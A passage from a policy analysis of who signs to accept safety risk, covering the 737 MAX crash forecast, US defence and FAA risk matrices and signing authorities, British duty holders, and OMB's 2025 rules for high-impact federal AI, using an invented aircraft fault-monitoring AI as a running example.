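The unit of exposure helps explain how such a decision could have seemed tolerable. If the 15.4 accidents are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, each aircraft has about one chance in 9,400 of a fatal crash per year. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would then have roughly a 2% chance of a crash between them. "Fifteen crashes" and "a 2% chance before the fix" describe the same estimated risk, but an official might well decide differently depending on which one they heard. Even a 2% chance is rated High in the defence matrix.

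The estimate also depended heavily on the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. The committee thought this far too optimistic, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator and would have lost the aircraft. It found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. If ten pilots in 100 failed instead of one, and everything else stayed the same, the lifetime forecast would rise to about 150 crashes and the chance of a crash before July to about 20%. The second crash makes the higher figure more plausible, but it does not prove that the assumption was wrong, because events with a 2% chance do happen.

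The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, confirmed to committee staff that the agency had decided the changes could wait, and said that it relied on pilots "to do certain things". He also said he was not familiar with the details of the forecast of 15 crashes. The forecast had reached a technical board, but the committee never learned which senior leaders, if any, knew of it.

The FAA defended itself by pointing to how quickly it had issued its emergency directive, as Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* reported. It completed a second analysis on 12 March 2019, after the Ethiopian crash. A later Department of Transportation review, covered in AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, found that the FAA had waited for better data before grounding the aircraft and had not overruled its own staff. The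 review also criticised the FAA's decade-old guidance on risk assessment and its lack of measurable data on human performance.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found similar weaknesses in the method. TARAM had no proper way to estimate how reliably crews would act in different circumstances. Most of its inputs had no stated uncertainty. Analysts chose whether to test how changing an input affected the result, and they varied only one input at a time. The FAA declined to discuss the 737 MAX analysis with the committee, so these criticisms concern the method in general.

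An override request can fail in the same way. "One in 20,000" is only as reliable as the 0.05 and the 0.001 used to calculate it, however precise it looks. The manager should see a range for each input and how the rating changes at the worst end of that range. For instance, if a real fault caused a fatal accident once in 50 flights instead of once in 1,000, a single override would carry a risk of one in 1,000 and be rated High.

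### Rating software by its control and testing

The 737 MAX analysts could draw on data about sensors and pilots, but a failure probability for the software itself is harder to justify. According to the Department of Defense standard, estimating one for a single software function is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". Engineers can measure how quickly copies of a hardware part wear out, but software usually does a particular job in a particular system, and any error is in every copy from the first day. The error may stay hidden until a specific input triggers it.

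The standard therefore assigns an index from 1 to 5 based on how bad the harm could be and how much control the software has.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can detect an error and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: there is time for an independent safeguard or operator to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
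| Redundant: independent safeguards cover each known hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs decisions, but no one has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the *level of rigour*, which is how thoroughly the developers must analyse and test the software. It is not a risk level. At index 1, they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 drops the design as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

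If the developers do not finish this work, the software's contribution to risk receives a default rating of High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk at that level. The FAA managers, by contrast, could leave a known hazard unassessed without any such consequence.

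The release monitor's place in this table depends on what other checks are in place. If mechanics still carry out independent checks that would catch the same faults, the monitor is probably redundant and has index 2. If the operator has cut those checks because it trusts the monitor, an aircraft may fly with a fault that the monitor missed, and index 1 is more appropriate. A second AI system that lifts holds within milliseconds would be autonomous and would also have index 1.

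The method has its own weakness: rigour measures effort, and a developer can complete every analysis and still miss a critical error. The standard claims only that the work increases confidence in the software and may make a mishap less likely, so completing it does not justify assigning a particular failure probability.

### Applying the ratings to AI

According to the reference site AcqNotes, defence programmes must put hazards from AI and autonomy through the same system safety assessment as other hazards. But the 2012 method assumes that developers can analyse a design and its code. If the release monitor is a neural network, its behaviour depends mostly on millions of numbers learned from data, and reading the code around them reveals little about which faults it will miss. Developers may therefore be unable to meaningfully complete the analysis for index 1, and under a strict reading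 the monitor would then be rated High by default. That seems harsh for a system that may have passed thousands of tests, but it requires the operator to show why those tests are good enough.

Rating the risk of an override is often easier than rating the AI system itself. The manager only needs to know how often similar holds turn out to be right, not why the monitor placed this one. Each time a mechanic inspects a held aircraft, the operator learns whether that hold was right. After an override, the operator learns this only if someone inspects the aircraft later, so a mechanic should check each released aircraft at its destination. Without those checks, frequent overrides leave managers with less evidence for rating the risk.

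Even a good record soon becomes out of date if the model changes. With 20 real faults in 400 inspected holds, the operator can be fairly confident that the true share is between about 3% and 8%. If the supplier updates the monitor every month, each version produces only about 33 holds and one or two real faults. Two faults in 33 holds are compatible with a true share from under 1% to about 20%. The operator could combine the data from several versions, but only if it has reason to think that they behave alike.

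The accident rate is even harder to estimate from one operator's experience. If managers overrode every hold, the operator would expect only one fatal accident in 50 years and would have about an 82% chance of having none in the first ten. Ten years without a fatal accident is therefore weak evidence that overriding is safe. The rate of one accident per 1,000 faulty flights has to come from engineering analysis or from the experience of many operators.

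The 33% figure also assumes that accidents happen independently, but one bad update or faulty batch of pumps could affect many aircraft in the same week. If accidents always came in pairs, the expected number of accidents over 20 years would still be 0.4, but the chance of at least one would fall to about 18%. An official who saw only that percentage would think the risk had nearly halved. The FAA's analysts had handled failures with a common cause by judgement, and the National Academies recommended that the agency examine numerical methods for them.

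The same fault can affect both a hold and the decision to override it. A manager may release an aircraft because the cockpit display looks normal, but if the display and the monitor use the same sensor, the display is not an independent check. Agreement between two AI systems trained on similar data calls for the same caution.

Some overrides have no useful history. A bank can count how many of its blocked payments turned out to be fraudulent, but a company whose AI agent asks to delete a customer database for the first time has no past cases to count. The company can still rate severity, though it may need to change the defence standard's dollar limits, since a $100,000 loss that is marginal for a weapons programme could close a small firm. It has only expert opinion to go on when rating likelihood. The FAA also allows this, but it does not accept a rating at the lowest level of its scale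 if the analysis rests largely on judgement.

Conditions that are new to the monitor can leave even an experienced operator in this position. The 5% figure describes an average hold under familiar conditions, so it may not apply to a new type of aircraft, or to the first winter at an airport much colder than any in the training data. The manager could then assume that the fault is real until someone has evidence otherwise. On that assumption, the chance of a fatal accident becomes one in 1,000, which counts as occasional, and the rating for that flight rises to High.

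## Matching each level of risk to a named official

A risk rating has no effect until a rule states who may accept a risk of that level. The US Department of Defense and the FAA both publish such rules as short lists, and both require more senior officials to accept higher risks. They differ on whether the people exposed to the risk must agree, and on which level of risk determines who must accept it. Local rules can also delegate the decision to someone much more junior.

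### The defence and FAA tables

| Risk level | US defence acquisition | FAA, for issues that cross its organisations |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component Acquisition Executive, with the user representative's formal concurrence | Associate or assistant administrator, or the Air Traffic Organization's chief operating officer |
| Serious | Official at Program Executive Officer level, with the user representative's formal concurrence | The FAA has no such level |
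| Medium | Programme manager | Managers in the affected organisations who have responsibility and authority for the issue |
| Low | Programme manager | Whoever each organisation's own guidance names |

The defence column comes from the Department of Defense instruction *Engineering of Defense Systems* (DoDI 5000.88, 2020). A programme manager runs one programme, such as a new helicopter. A Program Executive Officer oversees a group of programmes, and a Component Acquisition Executive heads acquisition for an armed service. The department's acquisition chief can also accept a High risk. The programme's lead systems engineer must document that the right official has accepted the risk before anyone faces the hazard.

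The defence safety standard does not name these posts. The text reproduced by AcqNotes requires acceptance by the appropriate authority "as defined in" another instruction, DoDI 5000.02. In November 2020 the Department of Defense moved the engineering rules from an older version of that instruction into DoDI 5000.88. The official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, has entries up to late August 2026 and records no change to DoDI 5000.88 since the move. (The department adopted "Department of War" as a secondary name in September 2025.) The current DoDI 5000.02 covers a different subject, so the standard's cross-reference now leads to the wrong document. An AI operator can avoid this problem by printing the signer's post on the acceptance form.

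The FAA table covers only issues that affect more than one of the agency's organisations; for other issues, each organisation follows its own rules. The signer depends on the *initial* risk, which takes into account existing precautions but not new ones. A hazard that starts at High therefore goes to an associate administrator even if analysts expect a new precaution to reduce it to Low. This is a sensible safeguard because an optimistic forecast about a precaution cannot move the decision to a more junior official.

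The two systems also treat shared risks differently. The FAA allows for several of its organisations to accept the same risk, and the office in charge must coordinate their decisions. In a joint defence programme, only the lead service's officials may accept a shared risk. The defence rule makes it easier to tell who is accountable, but crews from another service may fly with a risk their own service never accepted.

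### The acquisition reforms of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives (PAEs) would replace Program Executive Officers, the officials who accept Serious risks. He said authority would run directly from the programme manager to the PAE, who would be the "single accountable official" (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). Congress then passed a defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*, 2026). Many of its acquisition provisions codify Hegseth's strategy and an earlier executive order, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

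The services have moved quickly to set up PAEs. The Air Force had PAEs for all 17 of its portfolios by 4 July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*. Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy Establishes Portfolio Acquisition Executive for Aviation* (2026) announced that the Navy had set up a PAE for aviation in May. The Army planned to replace a dozen program executive offices with six PAEs within a year, according to Sherman's *Army identifies leadership slate for sweeping acquisition overhaul* (2025).

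The reforms have probably left the authority table unchanged. DoDI 5000.88 assigns Serious risks to the "program executive officer-level", a phrase broad enough to include PAEs. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonyms in the Air Force's acquisition process model until the underlying policies change. That notice is not about safety risk, so it supports this reading only indirectly. It also describes a memorandum that gives PAEs authority over most programmes' milestones, the decisions to move a programme into its next phase. Approving a milestone is different from accepting a High risk, and the authority to accept High risks appears to remain with the Component Acquisition Executive.

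The reforms change the position of the person who signs. If six Army executives take over the work of a dozen, each will on average face about twice as many Serious risks. They will also be under more pressure to deliver. Michael Duffey, the undersecretary for acquisition, described "an overall shift from a culture of compliance to one of calculated risk-taking", in Marine Corps Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025). A vendor's summary, Carahsoft's *Transforming the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System* (2025), says the executives can waive technical standards, except those that statute or safety requires. Even with that limit, an official whose main task is to deliver quickly has more to lose by refusing a risk.

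### An office or a person

Both tables assign authority to offices, so someone has to identify a person in each office who can be reached. The U.S. Air Force list of PAEs names an official for every portfolio. Five are colonels, five are brigadier generals and seven are civilians, so equally serious risks can go to people of different rank. The list also marks three of the 17 as "announced" and one as "acting". If a Serious risk arises while a post is changing hands, a rule that names only the office leaves it unclear who may sign.

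A rule that names only a person fails when that person leaves. According to Carahsoft, PAEs will serve four-year terms with a possible two-year extension, so a system in service for 20 years will have at least four of them. An operator should therefore attach the authority to the office and keep a dated record of who holds it and who deputises. It should also give each new holder a list of the risks that predecessors accepted, because they will be responsible for continuing to run those risks.

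### The lowest competent level or escalation

The FAA wants officials to accept risk at the lowest level that has both responsibility and authority for the issue. Managers close to an operation usually understand it better and can decide sooner. The difficulty is judging who has the authority. For example, the proposal to move the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport went to the tower's manager. If that manager had no power to move the route, the proposal needed to go to the lowest level above the tower that did.

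The defence table avoids this judgement because the risk level determines who signs. But a High risk may go to an executive who has never seen the equipment and depends entirely on a briefing.

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center manages aircraft and other systems from development to retirement. Its supplement to the service's safety rules, *The US Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2023), lets a programme manager send a risk to a more senior official regardless of its score. For example, a Medium risk that attracts much attention can go to the Program Executive Officer as a Serious one. Raising a Serious risk to High requires that officer's agreement, which should discourage managers from passing every awkward decision to more senior officials.

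A risk's rating can also move down. A fault rated Serious for a single engine may be only Medium for an aircraft with several engines, and the programme manager could then accept it. If two directorates disagree about the rating, the centre's safety office decides. This is a good arrangement, because otherwise the directorate that wanted the easier signature could choose the lower rating.

### Control of the money

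An official who controls the budget can pay to fix a problem, rather than only accept the risk or stop the operation. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* would give PAEs the authority to move money and adjust a system's features, which should make some Serious risks easier to remove.

Controlling the budget also creates a conflict of interest, because accepting a risk is nearly always the cheapest option in the current year. Suppose inspecting a held aircraft costs the invented operator $5,000, including the delay. Inspecting all 400 held aircraft would cost $2 million a year and would prevent an expected 0.02 fatal accidents compared with overriding every hold. That is $100 million for each accident prevented, or about $670,000 for each life if 150 people are on board. Most people would consider this well worth paying, but a maintenance manager would lose $2 million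 from the department's budget every year and probably never see the benefit.

The signer should therefore be senior enough to answer for both the cost of the repair and the consequences of a crash. That may be the chief executive in a small company, while in a larger one it could be a director who can order the repair and whom the company judges on safety as well as punctuality.

### A voice for the people exposed

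American defence rules give a system's users a say through the *user representative*, a command or agency that acts for them. For High risks, the U.S. Air Force (2015) explained that the representative must hold a rank equivalent to the acquisition executive's and concur before the executive accepts the risk. If the two disagree, crews should not use the system until the risk falls to an acceptable level or operational commanders accept it.

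This gives the representative more power than Gill described in 2012, when the accepting official could reject the users' recommendation. The 2020 instruction fits the Air Force's account better because it requires "formal concurrence" before the decision, although it does not specify what happens if the representative refuses. Under the exception for operational commanders, a commander who urgently needs the aircraft can accept a risk that the representative has refused, and the commander's crews will fly with it.

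The representative is also an imperfect substitute for the crews. A general who represents a flying command wants aircraft to be safe but also available, and usually will not be on board. Nobody in the procedure represents people living under the flight path.

Air Force workplace safety rules give exposed people a more direct say. Under the Air Mobility Command version, anyone assigned to the Air Force or under contract to it can report a hazard, anonymously if they wish. Supervisors must post notices about the more serious hazards and alert the affected employees and contractors. Anyone dissatisfied with the response can ask for a new investigation and then appeal through several levels, up to an assistant secretary. Each higher level has 20 days to reply.

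A 20-day appeal suits a standing acceptance, which may last for years, but it is too slow for a crew whose aircraft leaves in an hour. For a single override, the crew needs to be able to refuse before departure. Civil aviation already gives the captain this power, since US rules make the pilot in command responsible for deciding whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Passengers have no equivalent power, and they can hardly consent to a hold they have never heard about.

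### How tailoring moves the signature

Local rules can change who signs as well as how the matrix is drawn. The Life Cycle Management Center and the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which tests aircraft engines and other equipment, both belong to Air Force Materiel Command and supplement the same Air Force safety instruction, but they have moved the decision in opposite directions.

Arnold's supplement of May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), keeps acceptance within the complex.

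| Rating in the defence standard | Signer under DoDI 5000.88 | Arnold's name for the risk | Arnold's signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Component Acquisition Executive | High | Commander of the complex |
| Serious | Program Executive Officer level | Medium | Commander or director of a group or division |
| Medium or Low | Programme manager | Low | Commander or director of a squadron |

The commander can accept a High risk without the agreement of anyone outside the complex. Two higher safety offices receive notice within five working days of the acceptance.

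Reasonable arguments support this. The commander controls the test facilities and can stop a test, and many of the people in danger work at the complex. An acquisition executive in Washington would know much less about the equipment. The difference from DoDI 5000.88 may also reflect scope, since that instruction mainly covers programmes that develop and buy systems, whereas Arnold operates permanent facilities.

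Even so, the arrangement removes an important check. The commander who accepts the risk also has to get the tests done, and nobody outside can object in advance. A short test could be over before the higher safety offices learn about it. Arnold's labels add to the problem, because an outsider who sees a "Medium" risk on its list may not realise that it would be Serious under the defence standard. Arnold is stricter about software, where it treats a Serious risk as High, so the decision goes to the commander of the complex.

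At the Life Cycle Management Center, the safety office reviews every High or Serious risk package before other organisations see it. The responsible authority then signs a formal memorandum. The centre also keeps a database where higher safety offices can look up the High and Serious risks that senior officials have accepted.

The centre's suggested probability bands are stricter than those in the defence standard's appendix. The centre counts accidents per flight hour, sortie or use, and its "occasional" band begins at one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000. The release monitor's one in 20,000 chance of a fatal accident per override is therefore "occasional" under the centre's bands, which raises the rating from Serious to High.

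Applied by analogy to AI, the schemes would send the same override to very different people. The Arnold rows depend on Arnold's own matrix giving the same rating as the standard.

| Scheme | Rating of one override | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Defence standard with DoDI 5000.88 | Serious | Program Executive Officer level |
| Life Cycle Management Center's bands | High | Component Acquisition Executive |
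| Arnold's general rule | Medium | Commander or director of a group or division |
| Arnold's software rule | High | Commander of the complex |
| FAA | High | Associate administrator or equivalent |

The chance of a crash is the same in every row. An auditor who finds a valid signature on an override should therefore also ask who set the bands and when. If a company loosens its bands, some decisions will pass from a senior official to a junior one. The senior official should have to sign for that change, so that the junior one cannot approve it alone.

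### Britain's duty holders

In the American defence table, officials who buy equipment accept its risks and the users concur. British military aviation gives the main responsibility to the commanders who operate the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence adopted this arrangement after the loss of Nimrod XV230 in 2006.

Haddon-Cave's review, published in October 2009, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork to complete. According to the review, the officer who led the Nimrod support team held personal, written authority for airworthiness but handed the safety case to a subordinate, who left much of it to a safety manager with too little experience and supervision.

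The Nimrod therefore had a named person responsible for its airworthiness before the accident, but other people were making the judgements. He needed to examine the work, and the commanders whose crews flew the aircraft needed a clear duty to question it. Adding another name to the form would not have achieved either.

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the commanders and equipment teams. Its rules set out three levels of *duty holder*, each personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying in their area. A Delivery Duty Holder is typically the commander of an air station, an Operating Duty Holder is a more senior commander, and the Senior Duty Holder is normally the head of a service.

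Duty holders must keep that risk tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". This British legal test requires further precautions unless their cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A station commander who cannot meet the test refers the risk to the next duty holder up. The commander can also restrict or stop the flying.

The American table mainly requires a sufficiently senior official to accept the remaining risk. A British duty holder must also show why the organisation has not reduced it further. In the case of the release monitor, the duty holder would have to explain why a mechanic could not inspect the aircraft before it left. Avoiding a two-hour delay would rarely be a good enough reason.

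The British system also has a weakness, because duty holders depend on other organisations for modifications. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024) gives safety direction to users and to Senior Responsible Owners, the officials who answer for acquisition programmes, and covers equipment from the start of a programme until disposal. A duty holder can stop an aircraft from flying but may have to wait for an equipment team to find the money for a repair.

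There is little evidence on whether duty holders have made flying safer. In April 2014, the Royal Air Force stopped flying its air cadet gliders because it could not be sure they were airworthy, and many cadets went without gliding for years. The decision shows that the service was willing to give up flying for safety, although cadet gliding is easier to give up than a combat mission. Earlier, in July 2012, two Tornado jets collided over the Moray Firth, killing three of the four crew. Neither jet had a collision warning system, although the ministry had been considering one since the 1990s. Duty holders were in place by then, but they could not fit equipment that the ministry had not yet supplied.

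A simple comparison of accident rates before and after 2010 would not show whether duty holders reduced accidents. British forces ended combat operations in Afghanistan in 2014 and retired several old aircraft types during the same period, including the Nimrod, and either change could have reduced accidents on its own. The case for the British arrangement rests mostly on the reasoning that a commander who can stop the flying has to justify letting it continue.

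### Signers for the release monitor

The invented operator can combine these rules. US airlines must already name an *accountable executive*, who has final authority over operations and controls the money and staff. That person is the natural choice to accept High risks. A director of operations can accept Serious risks, and a shift maintenance manager can accept Medium and Low ones.

| Decision | Defence rating and signer | FAA rating and signer | Who must concur |
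|---|---|---|---|
| One override under familiar conditions | Serious: director of operations | High: accountable executive | Chief pilot for Serious; a board member responsible for safety for High |
| One override under conditions new to the monitor | High: accountable executive | High: accountable executive | Board member responsible for safety |
| A regular practice of overriding every hold | High: accountable executive | High: accountable executive | Board member responsible for safety |

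The chief pilot represents the crews, and the board member has to consider the passengers as well. If either refuses, the aircraft stays on the ground until a mechanic has inspected it. The captain can also refuse the flight after everyone else has agreed. A captain's willingness to fly should not lower how senior the signing official must be, because the passengers are exposed to the risk too.

The operator has to choose one rating method for single overrides before it appoints anyone. The FAA rating is the better choice if overrides are rare. At 20 a year, the accountable executive would receive a request every two or three weeks and could review each one properly. At 400 a year, the executive would receive more than one a day and would be tempted to approve them without proper review. Sending the requests to the director of operations would only give the director the same problem. An operator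 with that many overrides should reduce the false alarms or inspect more aircraft.

The accountable executive cannot be awake all the time, so the operator needs named deputies. A deputy should have the same power to ground an aircraft and pay for an inspection, and should answer personally for the decision. The director of operations is a poor choice as deputy for High risks, because the director could then accept both levels of risk and is also responsible for keeping flights on time.

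The shift maintenance manager, who is the easiest to reach at night, will rarely be able to sign. On the defence matrix, a catastrophic risk becomes Medium only if its probability is below one in a million. Since a real fault causes a fatal accident once in 1,000 flights, the chance that the hold is correct must be below one in 1,000. To be about 95% confident of that from inspection records alone, the operator would need roughly 3,000 comparable holds with no real faults. At 400 holds a year, that would take seven and a half years, even if every hold were comparable. The manager could sign sooner only with strong engineering evidence, such as a test proving that a disconnected sensor had caused the alarm and that the equipment it monitors was working.

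## How AI rules and AI developers assign the signature

The invented operator borrowed its list of signers from aviation and defence. Rules written for AI also assign decisions to particular people, but only some require a named person to accept a risk.

### The federal memorandum

The closest existing model is M-25-21, the April 2025 memorandum in which OMB told US federal agencies how to use *high-impact* AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including traffic control, medical diagnosis, pre-employment screening and detecting fraud against government programmes.

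Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment and notes any concerns or gaps. The person accepting the risk must have these comments when making the decision, and that person's signature is the last item in the assessment.

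OMB keeps this standing acceptance separate from the security authorisation that federal information systems already need, so an official cannot cite approval of the software as proof that someone has accepted how the agency uses its output.

The signature requirement was new in 2025. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares the memorandum with the Biden administration's 2024 version, which required an impact assessment but no explicit acceptance of risk. The 2024 version also gave the independent review to the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board, whereas now any uninvolved colleague can do it. The new version makes it clearer who answers for the system, but the reviewer may be much more junior than the signer.

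OMB wants "trained and accountable" officials to accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages agencies to choose people responsible for the mission the AI supports. For example, a benefits manager would sign the risk acceptance for a system that screens benefit claims, and may also depend on that system to meet the office's targets.

Unlike the FAA, OMB does not reserve the highest risks for more senior officials. A use is either high-impact or not, so a system that could injure people does not need a more senior signer than one that could delay a loan. An agency may add its own levels, and would have to for its rule to resemble the defence table.

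### Waivers and pilots

OMB does reserve one decision for a senior official, which is whether to waive a minimum practice such as testing or independent review. Only the chief AI officer may grant a waiver, and the officer cannot delegate this power. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to essential work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid.

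Langevin considers the second ground more permissive than the Biden administration's. That is doubtful, because the 2024 memorandum used almost the same words. The test is loose in both versions, since the official who applies it must also promote AI in the agency.

Oddly, a middle manager can accept a grave risk as long as the assessment is complete, but only the chief AI officer can approve leaving part of it out. OMB may have worried more about agencies skipping safeguards than about managers misjudging risks. The chief AI officer can apparently also waive the whole impact assessment, including the signature, which leaves the waiver as the only record of who let the system run.

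Waivers expire unless the officer renews them, but acceptances do not expire. Agencies must update an impact assessment periodically and reassess the system after a significant modification. OMB does not specify whether anyone has to sign the updated version, so an acceptance could still stand after the system has changed and the official who signed it has left.

Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People affected must be able to opt out where possible. OMB sets no maximum size or length, so an agency could keep a system in a pilot for a long time before anybody had to sign for its risk, although the chief AI officer's name would at least be on the certification.

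None of this covers a single override. Suppose a federal agency used the release monitor on its own aircraft. The monitor would almost certainly be high-impact, and an official would sign for its routine use. But if a manager released an aircraft that the monitor had held, the manager would be acting against the monitor's output, so that output would not be the basis for the decision. The agency would have to train the system's operators and ensure suitable human oversight, but no one would have to sign for the override. An agency that wants someone to formally accept the risk of a single override has to write that rule itself.

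### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices and had to safely discontinue any high-impact use that did not comply. This default is stricter than the FAA's, which lets an existing operation continue while its managers decide whether to sign.

Many agencies missed the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes replies from some of the 28 agencies its reporters contacted. The Department of Labor had paused or ended every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the required entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation,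 Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updates and did not respond.

NASA said that its one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but its public inventory of AI uses, which every agency must keep, listed the independent review as unfinished. If NASA was already using the system, then either nobody had signed to accept the risk or someone had signed without the reviewer's comments.

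The inventories do not show which it was. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine questions about risk management for deployed high-impact uses, including testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safes and appeals. None covers who accepted the risk, what post that person held, or whether anyone signed. The assessments may not be public either. The Department of Labor, for instance, keeps its assessment form in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop. OMB could close much of this gap by adding a field for the signer's post and the date.

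Agencies often left even the nine questions unanswered. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a separate register built from OMB's data, lists 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported a completed impact assessment for 37 of them and an unfinished one for 91, and gave no answer for 317.

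The register's figures look worse than they are, because the 445 include pilots and systems still in development, for which answers are not required. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 but had deployed only 90, according to Government Executive (2026). OMB's file may also omit some details that agencies added around the deadline. A blank therefore does not prove that an agency skipped the work. But a signature should follow a finished assessment, and agencies have publicly reported very few.

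Waivers have been even rarer. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using one. It had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had labelled the tool not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Langevin's comparison of four agencies' plans found that Labor and a small court services agency expected to issue no waivers, while Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed any.

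Under the previous memorandum, agencies had relied on extensions instead. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) reports that 206 AI uses had received extensions of up to a year.

### Avoiding the signature

Waivers may have been scarce because agencies were complying, but agencies also had an easier way to avoid the requirements. An official can document that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse this finding but does not have to approve it first or renew it every year. Once a use is no longer treated as high-impact, the agency does not need the assessment, the review or the signature.

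FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that agencies made this finding for 110 uses. That is about one for every four uses they labelled high-impact. Brookings matched entries from the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label, including nine that the Department of Justice used for law enforcement. Eight uses had gained the label. Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy removed the label from two office assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system.

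Some of these changes were probably right. An assistant that drafts emails is seldom the basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and requiring a signed assessment for every such tool would produce many careless signatures. But outsiders can hardly check agencies' most common reason, that the AI was not a "principal basis" for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to answer.

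The dispute has continued since the deadline. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The advice and the list can both be correct if a human evaluator relies mainly on other evidence. But an evaluator with hundreds of applications may follow the AI's ranking nearly every time, and the agency would still describe the AI as support.

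A rule about overrides can avoid this argument. Nobody has to estimate how much the release monitor influenced a manager, because the departure system records whether the monitor held the aircraft.

### What the auditors found

Two inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, published findings in September 2026 that go beyond what agencies reported about themselves.

The Small Business Administration had told OMB that it had no high-impact uses, but its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them and had never convened its AI governance board. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) also describes a disagreement over a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which was missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans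 as fraudulent. OMB's list mentions both loans and fraud detection, so the inspector general seems to have the better case. A pilot can be exempt from the minimum practices only if the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks it centrally.

An inspector general examined five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service and found that only one had documents describing how staff had tested it, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Staff told the auditors that they had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting the checks. The agency promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

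The tax agency's case shows why missing paperwork matters even if the work was good. The official who signs usually did not run the tests, so without a record of them, the official has to rely on what the developers say.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, criticised the Small Business Administration in May for not consistently following the reporting rules. These audits cover few agencies, and auditors may choose those where they expect problems. They are still evidence against the memorandum's main assumption, that agencies will find their own high-impact uses and stop the ones that do not comply.

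### Autonomous weapons and military AI

OMB's memorandum excludes national security systems. It refers agencies to other policies for these systems, including the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in January 2023.

The directive requires two senior reviews of autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before the armed forces field it, a second review is required, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The second review matters because test results are available by then and the finished weapon may differ from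 the plan.

Each of the three officials can block a weapon by withholding approval. But no single official is accountable for the decision, and each may assume that the other two have reviewed the weapon more carefully. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

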